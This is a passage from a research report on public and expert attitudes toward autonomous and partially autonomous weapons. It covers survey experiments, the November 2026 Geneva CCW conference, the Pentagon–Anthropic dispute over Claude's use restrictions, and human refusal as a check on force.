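| Moral outcome | Yes | What it does | Fewer civilian deaths |
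| Operational outcome | No | What it does | More successful missions |
| Technology sceptic | No | The weapon itself | Long experience of the technology working |

The "moral outcome" group helps to explain the dispute between Carpenter and Horowitz. People in this group may sincerely and strongly oppose autonomous weapons because they expect civilians to die, then sincerely support the same weapons, without changing their moral values, if the evidence shows that fewer civilians would die.

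For partially autonomous weapons, requiring an operator's approval should satisfy people who object to machines deciding to kill, but it should satisfy the "moral outcome" group only if the operator catches mistakes. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that the operator would.

Opinions about other weapons suggest that people can object strongly to a weapon itself. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans about military strikes that varied at random in the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Civilian deaths mattered most. But people also clearly ranked the weapons, from cyber attacks as the most acceptable to nuclear weapons as the least, even when the deaths and chance of success were the same. They often preferred a strike with a weapon they disliked less to one that would kill fewer people. The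 experiment did not include autonomous weapons, so it does not show where they would rank.

### Rivals and allies

Support also depends on what other countries do. *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) describes a study of 2,500 Americans in which learning that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for the weapons. This agrees with the Gallup result on foreign competition.

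The study concludes that security concerns can override opposition to weapons that people consider taboo. Fear of an enemy is a good explanation for why people accept a weapon more readily when rivals are building it, but it doesn't explain well why allies have the same effect. A weapon may also seem more normal, or more likely to work, once friendly governments are building it. If so, campaigners have as much reason to worry about British or French programmes as about Chinese ones.

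Learning about foreign competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit the weapons. These results do not show how much human control people want. Someone who wants to keep up with China might be just as content with a drone whose operator approves each strike, but the study seems not to have offered that choice.

### What officers and cadets trust

Carpenter found in 2013 that veterans, serving personnel and military families opposed autonomous weapons more than other Americans did, even though such weapons could reduce the danger to soldiers. Active-duty troops opposed them most. However, only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about five active-duty troops.

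*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) provides better evidence from officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. In October 2023, nearly 100 officers each read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army uses in a large war. Nine features of the technology varied at random, including its precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed. This design, called a conjoint experiment, let Lushenko estimate the effect of each feature separately.

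The officers rated their trust in each technology. The table converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths, instead of none to two | −31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +11 |
| Full autonomy, instead of control shared with a person | −9 |
| International regulation, instead of none | +9 |
| Gathering intelligence, instead of strikes | +7 |
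| High contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +5 |

Human control therefore mattered nearly as much as precision. If the effects add up, officers would trust a fully autonomous technology with maximum precision about as much as one with shared control and moderate precision. Civilian deaths had a much larger effect than either. The combination of full autonomy and strikes lowered trust by 12 points, and one officer wrote that precision should exceed 95% for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

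The officers trusted shared control most, with an average of 68, followed by manual operation and then full autonomy, at 59. This is the clearest evidence that some people prefer partial automation to either extreme, although officers have professional reasons for wanting it that civilians may not share.

It is unclear what the officers were rating. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions, but the scenario describes a technology that Army forces use against an enemy, and some versions of it carry out strikes. His earlier article about the same experiment, *Trust but Verify* (Modern War Institute), treats it as a study of battlefield weapons, which fits the scenario better. The officers were also volunteers. In addition, an officer can trust a weapon to work as intended and still think it wrong to use.

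In November 2023, Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 cadets training to become officers at American universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate versions, particularly when these contributed a lot to the mission. This is a concern if the next generation of officers is expected to be the main check on faulty software. The difference could come from age or inexperience. If it comes from inexperience, the cadets may become more cautious as they serve.

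### Who gets the blame

People might accept a weapon more readily if they knew whom to hold responsible when it went wrong. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) tested how people assign blame by asking 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany to judge a war crime. In the scenario, a general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, but its pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that the pilot was human, and the rest read that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions.

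Participants judged the bombing equally wrong in both cases but distributed the blame differently. The differences in the table are in standard deviations, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large.

| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot more responsible than AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General more responsible after sending the AI than after sending a human | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

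People thus moved part of the blame from the pilot to the general, while the average responsibility of the two together hardly changed. This somewhat weakens the fear that nobody would be blamed for a strike by an autonomous weapon, at least by the public. It may also explain why promising that officers would be held accountable had no visible effect in the Prague experiment, if participants already assumed that someone in command would answer for the strike.

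But people also blamed the AI pilot. On average, they rated its moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, although most philosophers think blaming software makes no sense. Kneer and Christen warn that commanders or manufacturers could exploit this tendency to deflect blame from themselves. Even the general who sent the AI received less blame than a human pilot who dropped the bombs himself.

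The experiment did not include an operator who approves a target proposed by software, the person who matters most for partially autonomous weapons. She would be in the moral crumple zone that Elish describes if people blamed her as much as the human pilot, but would share the blame with the machine if they treated her more like the general.

One experiment suggests that the public might also blame an operator for refusing a strike. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, participants judged a drone pilot who had to choose between stopping a terrorist attack and sparing a child. They held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. An operator who expects this reaction has a reason to approve doubtful strikes, which would weaken the check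 the public wants her to provide.

### Experiments that vary human oversight

In a 2023 study by Kreps and colleagues, which Lushenko summarises, greater accuracy and less machine control both increased public support for military AI. A bachelor's thesis by Biester at the University of Twente found that young adults trusted an AI system significantly more when it supported a human decision than when it engaged targets by itself. A student thesis is modest evidence, but few other experiments directly compare decision support with a system that acts alone.

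In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in the United States and Israel. It varies whether an operator or a machine decides to carry out a drone strike, and whether the target is presented in words or pictures. The article states what he expected to find but reports no results. The Israeli sample would help fill a gap in the polling.

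Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a trial with about 1,500 American adults in May 2026. Half consider AI weapons and half consider AI judges. Within each half, some read about a fully autonomous system and others about one in which a human authorises each decision or can override it. Participants first choose between the AI system and the existing human one, with no indication that either performs better. They then see the AI improve by 1%, 5%, 10% and so on, until they accept it or reject every offer.

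This design would measure how much people value human oversight. If they needed a 20% improvement in civilian protection to accept the autonomous weapon but only 5% to accept the supervised one, oversight would be worth about 15 percentage points to them. Some participants also decide whether to increase or cancel a $100 donation to Stop Killer Robots, at a small cost to themselves, which tests how strongly they hold their views. The researchers planned to collect responses between 15 and 29 May, and the registry showed no results by June.

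The public may see a human in the loop differently from a human on the loop, but the trial will not measure that difference because "authorises or can override" combines the two.

### Human control and accuracy together

The available evidence suggests that a human in the loop raises support among Americans when accuracy stays the same. Most people in the Prague experiment wanted a pilot when the risk was equal, and the war-college officers trusted shared control more than full autonomy when precision and civilian deaths were the same. But the pilot in the Prague experiment flew an ordinary remote-controlled drone and chose the target himself. No published experiment seems to have compared a drone with terminal guidance to a fully autonomous weapon of equal accuracy.

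There is less evidence on whether an error-prone machine loses support even when a person approves its strikes. The share of Americans choosing the piloted drone fell from about 87% to 39% when it became somewhat more likely than the autonomous one to hit civilians, so people do not excuse every mistake just because a human made the decision. But the piloted drone's mistakes were presumably the pilot's rather than the software's. People might be more forgiving of software whose mistakes an operator usually catches, or they might conclude that such software should not be used in weapons. Lushenko's estimate for precision does not settle this either, because it is an average over manual, shared and fully autonomous control.

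No study appears to have separated the software's errors from the errors that remain after a person has checked them. An experiment could do so by asking people to choose between three hypothetical weapons:

| Weapon | Wrong targets among 100 the software proposes | Operator | Wrong targets struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Rejects 8 of the wrong ones | 2 |
| B | 2 | Approves all 100 | 2 |
| C | 2 | None | 2 |

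All three strike two wrong targets. A preference for B over C would show that people value a human decision even when it changes nothing. A preference for B over A would show that unreliable software alarms them even when an operator corrects most of its mistakes. If they preferred A, seeing that the operator corrects mistakes would presumably reassure them. Present-day weapons most resemble A, though their operators may reject fewer of the wrong targets.

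## The political record: how governments, companies and campaigners treat partial autonomy

In 2026, two disputes tested what governments will commit to on human control: one among states at the United Nations in Geneva, where they had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers. Both mainly concerned weapons that need no human decision to strike, rather than the partially autonomous weapons that armies use every day.

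### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The 128 member states of the CCW met on 16 November to review the treaty. To give them a text to work from, an expert group had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement, and it adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). In March, the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. The phrase combines "judgment", the word American diplomats prefer, with "control", the word most other states want.

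The conference had to decide only whether to start negotiating. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. The Irish-led plan set aside 25 days for talks in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish a binding treaty within a year.

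Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Either way, they are a large majority, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

Russia held up the opening day by disputing the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The majority then gave way step by step. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty.

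| When | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
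| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference adopted the last version just before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The outcome is a small advance, because drafting an instrument goes further than listing its elements. But no state accepted a new limit on any weapon, and the United States or Russia can block a binding text again in 2028.

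### The reasons each side gave

The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty and wanted each state to impose its own controls in line with the laws of war. Russia repeated its view that those laws are enough, and argued that any outcome must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

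Most of the other governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) adds that prosecutors would struggle to prove a commander's intent if her drone lost its radio link and then killed someone unforeseeably. He also criticises the experts' report because it assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons. The report covers human control before and during use, but he points out that once jamming cuts the link, people have control only through the decisions they made before launch.

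The difficulty of verifying partial autonomy is a better argument for the sceptics than the ones they stressed. A drone that strikes a truck its pilot has marked can look identical to one that chooses the truck on its own, and the difference may be a software setting. Inspectors could count missiles under older arms treaties, but they could not easily verify this setting, and a government could change it in wartime. A treaty might then bind mainly the states that would have shown restraint anyway. Supporters can answer that the laws of war have the same weakness and still influence how armies train, buy weapons and punish their own soldiers.

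States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They have support. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. But the United States and Russia joined neither of the earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one. Even members may leave when they feel endangered. ThePrint notes that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

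### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. It allowed the military to use Claude for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. This account comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

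Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on practical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

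Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore less about how Claude would be used in 2026 than about who could rule out a use. The word "lawful" mattered because no general American law requires a person to approve each strike, so using a fully autonomous weapon that had passed the Pentagon's own review could have counted as lawful.

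The government's best argument is about dependability. Thayer (2026) argues in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The California court found that Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor enforce its restrictions technically, so the restrictions depended on the Pentagon following the contract.

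Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work on security grounds. He also mentioned a law that could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling.

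| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing the company for its public criticism, and had no basis to expect sabotage | A supplier able to alter how its product works can be a risk, whatever its motives |
| Qualification | The Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes | The dissenting judge held that the law covers subversion and deception, not open contract terms |

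The rulings do not directly contradict each other, because the appeals court applied a law that defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. Neither court decided whether AI should control weapons.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling threatens all defence contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The designation stands until the court decides. Vincent (2026) also reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI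 work off Claude by October.

### Proposals in Congress

The dispute led some lawmakers to call for legislation on military AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Rocco notes that a group of former defence and intelligence officials from both parties also wrote to Congress asking it to investigate the designation. The main proposal, the bill by Senators Coons and Reed, does not seem to have passed by early December.

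Congress could write human control into law in at least two ways. It could turn the Pentagon's existing directive into a statute, which would stop a defense secretary from weakening its review requirement on his own. But the directive does not require a human in the loop, so the statute would not either. Or Congress could require an operator to approve each lethal strike, as most Americans say they want. Lawmakers would then have to make exceptions for weapons such as ships' guns that shoot down missiles, and the law's value would depend on how narrow those exceptions were. They would also have to specify what the operator must see and how much time she must have to decide, so that she does not approve strikes without assessing them.

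A rule of the second kind would also have removed much of the dispute over weapons between Anthropic and the Pentagon. "All lawful uses" would no longer have included strikes that nobody approved, so Anthropic would not have needed its own clause to exclude them.

Congress has gone furthest on nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill would have prohibited spending on any system that launches them without meaningful human control. The bill failed, but the defence authorisation act for 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use them. This was comparatively easy to pass because hardly anyone argues for automating the decision and the military gives up nothing it wants. Limits on autonomous drones would probably be harder to pass, because jamming gives the military a strong reason to want drones that can attack without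 an operator.

### Whether promising a human in the loop wins acceptance

French policy bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones, according to AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*. Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien, deputy director of the French defence ministry's AI agency, told AFP that a commander always exercises "appropriate control", which varies with the system and the circumstances. France can therefore call for a strict treaty mandate while building increasingly automated weapons.

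In this sense the promise works well, because it keeps partially autonomous weapons out of the debate. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda in Geneva was "very narrow" and left out much of the AI already used on the battlefield, particularly for generating targets. Target-generating software probably influences far more strikes than fully autonomous weapons do.

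American officials made the same promise during the war with Iran. They confirmed that they were using AI but said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. AI's possible role in the strike on the school in Minab still drew criticism. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what supervision would ensure that an operator uses her own judgment instead of simply approving the machine's recommendations.

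The promise also has limited value when a government will not commit to it. The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but would not accept a contract that prohibited this. Most states in Geneva wanted the same kind of commitment in law. So the promise seems to reassure people about weapons that already exist, but it has not persuaded most governments that binding rules are unnecessary. It is harder to tell from this record whether the promise reassures voters, since nobody knows how the French public would react if its government stopped making it.

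### Whether saying "not yet" delays rules

Governments have argued that fully autonomous weapons do not exist. In a 2017 paper for the Geneva talks, Russia described the lack of working examples as the main problem with the discussion. The argument has some merit, because diplomats who regulate an imaginary weapon may ban something harmless and miss what armies eventually build. But it is not a sufficient reason to wait, since CCW members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army was known to have used them in war.

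By 2026 the argument about whether the weapons exist was no longer central. Russia and the United States publicly cited existing law, national discretion and procedure instead. The argument may have caused delays in earlier years, but the opponents did not need it to block the mandate in November.

The same observation can support a restriction. According to AFP, Amodei said this year that the most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and Anthropic used this as a reason to prohibit them now. But a restriction based on reliability may not last, because if the models improve enough, the company will have to find another reason for the restriction or drop it.

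### The disclosures of June and August

In June 2026, a Ukrainian supplier described the 2024 test in which drones chose their own targets, and in August the press reported the investigation into the Zaporizhzhia strike. If a lack of real cases had been keeping governments from changing their positions, these reports should have led some to do so by November.

The number of states in favour of negotiations did rise, but the available counts measure different things.

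| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiating on the basis of the experts' draft |
| August 2026 | Over 70 | Negotiating on the basis of the experts' draft |
| November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |

The first two figures, from Stop Killer Robots (2025) and Stop Killer Robots (2026), are comparable, but most of the time between them passed before the June report. The third figure is based on a looser test. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign also counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument in principle. Many of the 98 had therefore probably held that view for years.

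No government appears to have said publicly that either disclosure changed its position. The main opponents did not change theirs. In early September, days after the Zaporizhzhia report, their resistance was already making diplomats doubt that the talks would succeed (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Russia had another reason not to treat the strike as an argument for new rules, because the drone was its own.

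The disclosures mainly gave new examples to people who already wanted a treaty. Castellanos-Jankiewicz opens his article with both of them. The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC were more careful. In August, two months after the account of the Ukrainian test, they wrote that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously. This implies that it had not happened yet, perhaps because Ukraine had never confirmed the test. Partial autonomy makes such cases easy to dispute, because a government can nearly always point to a person who chose the area, the petrol station or the moment of launch.

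### Whether each step makes the next seem normal

Small steps can make a large change easier to accept. An army that trusts software to steer a drone over the last 500 metres may later trust it over two kilometres, then let the software suggest a target, and finally let it choose one. No one has to defend the whole change at once. Ukraine has already taken the first steps with its drones, and both Ukraine and Russia are now testing software that chooses targets.

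That sequence shows what armies are doing, but not that familiarity is the cause. Jamming and a shortage of soldiers would push armies in the same direction even if everyone found each step as alarming as the first. To show normalisation, a researcher would need evidence that people accept a step more readily because of the one before. The closest evidence is the experiment in which Americans became more supportive of the weapons after learning that other countries, including allies, were developing them.

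Attitudes to armed drones offer a historical parallel, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 probably did more to change them than the gradual arrival of drones did. In July 2001, the American ambassador to Israel said that his government opposed Israel's targeted killings. Sixteen months later, the CIA killed a group of suspected al-Qaeda members in Yemen with a missile from a drone, and such strikes became routine under the next two presidents.

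Some evidence points the other way. Public opposition in the Ipsos polls was the same in 2021 as in 2018, and more governments asked for negotiations as the weapons spread. Anthropic's conduct fits both views. The company loosened its terms for military customers several times, as the theory predicts, then accepted a large commercial loss rather than loosen them further. A clear line between partial and full autonomy may make it easier to stop there, because everyone can see when someone proposes to cross it. No comparable line separates a weapon that locks on at 500 metres from one that locks on at two kilometres, so normalisation is more likely within partial autonomy, where few people are looking for it.

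### Soldiers who can refuse

A government that needs thousands of people to use force needs those people to agree, or at least to obey. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch warned that fully autonomous weapons would let a dictator attack his own citizens without worrying that the troops might change sides. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that AI able to replace these people would let a very small group seize power.

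Casualties are a second restraint. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who must consent to a war will hesitate, because they will have to fight it and pay for it. If machines do the fighting, leaders face less grief and anger at home.

Soldiers have sometimes refused orders, with important results. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the US helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and Vietnamese villagers and got some of the villagers out alive.

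Both halves of the argument have serious weaknesses. Soldiers often obey, and Thompson was an exception at My Lai, where American troops killed hundreds of unarmed people. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors had him imprisoned, and other officers carried out the order. Refusal does not always protect people either, since soldiers who ignore an elected government can stage a coup.

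Casualties were becoming less of a restraint on leaders long before weapons became autonomous. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that it could continue bombing Libya beyond the legal limit of 60 days without approval from Congress, partly because the operation involved no ground troops and put few Americans at risk. Even heavy casualties do not always restrain a leader. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of casualties.

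These objections show that the safeguard is unreliable, but not that it is worthless. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse, which may deter some orders that historians never hear about. He would not have the same doubt about software unless someone had designed it to refuse unlawful orders. He might then order engineers to remove that feature, but he would need their cooperation too.

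Partial autonomy can weaken the safeguard of human refusal well before anyone fields a fully autonomous force, because fewer people have to agree to an attack even when a human remains in the loop. Suppose an unlawful attack requires 100 drones, each with its own pilot, and each pilot has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 99%. If one operator can manage 25 drones, the attack needs only four operators, and that chance falls to about 19%. Real refusals are not independent, since one soldier's example encourages others, and a single refusal rarely stops an attack. But a commander can find four loyal operators much more easily than 100.

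The Anthropic dispute raised the possibility that suppliers, as well as soldiers, could refuse some uses of a weapon. The company's clause would have prohibited certain uses regardless of what an individual operator thought. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, replied that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". His objection is reasonable because voters did not choose Anthropic's management, which could also refuse uses the public wanted. A soldier's refusal of a clearly unlawful order has a basis in military law, whereas Anthropic was relying on a contract that the Pentagon could decline to sign.

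### Public opinion and weapons policy

Campaigners commission polls in the hope that governments will respond to them, but there is little sign so far that governments do. Most respondents in the international polls opposed fully autonomous weapons for years, but no treaty followed. In early 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted a human to make the final decision, but the Pentagon cut ties with the supplier that insisted on a version of that rule.

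Public opinion may still have an effect. Governments may avoid deploying some weapons because they expect a public reaction, and France and Ukraine may have announced their bans partly for that reason. Opinion could also matter more after a disaster than in ordinary years, when few people base their votes on weapons policy.

Studies of other policies have reached different conclusions about how much public opinion influences politicians. Gilens and Page (2014) compared American policy with public preferences on 1,779 questions and found that ordinary citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for wealthy people and interest groups. Other political scientists dispute this, partly because the wealthy and everyone else usually want the same thing. In an experiment by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020), current and former members of Israel's parliament were more willing to support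 military action when they read that the public favoured it. But a decision to go to war is far more visible than a rule about who approves a drone's target, so the result may not apply to such rules. No published study seems to have tested whether legislators or defence ministers change their minds about autonomous weapons when they learn what voters think.
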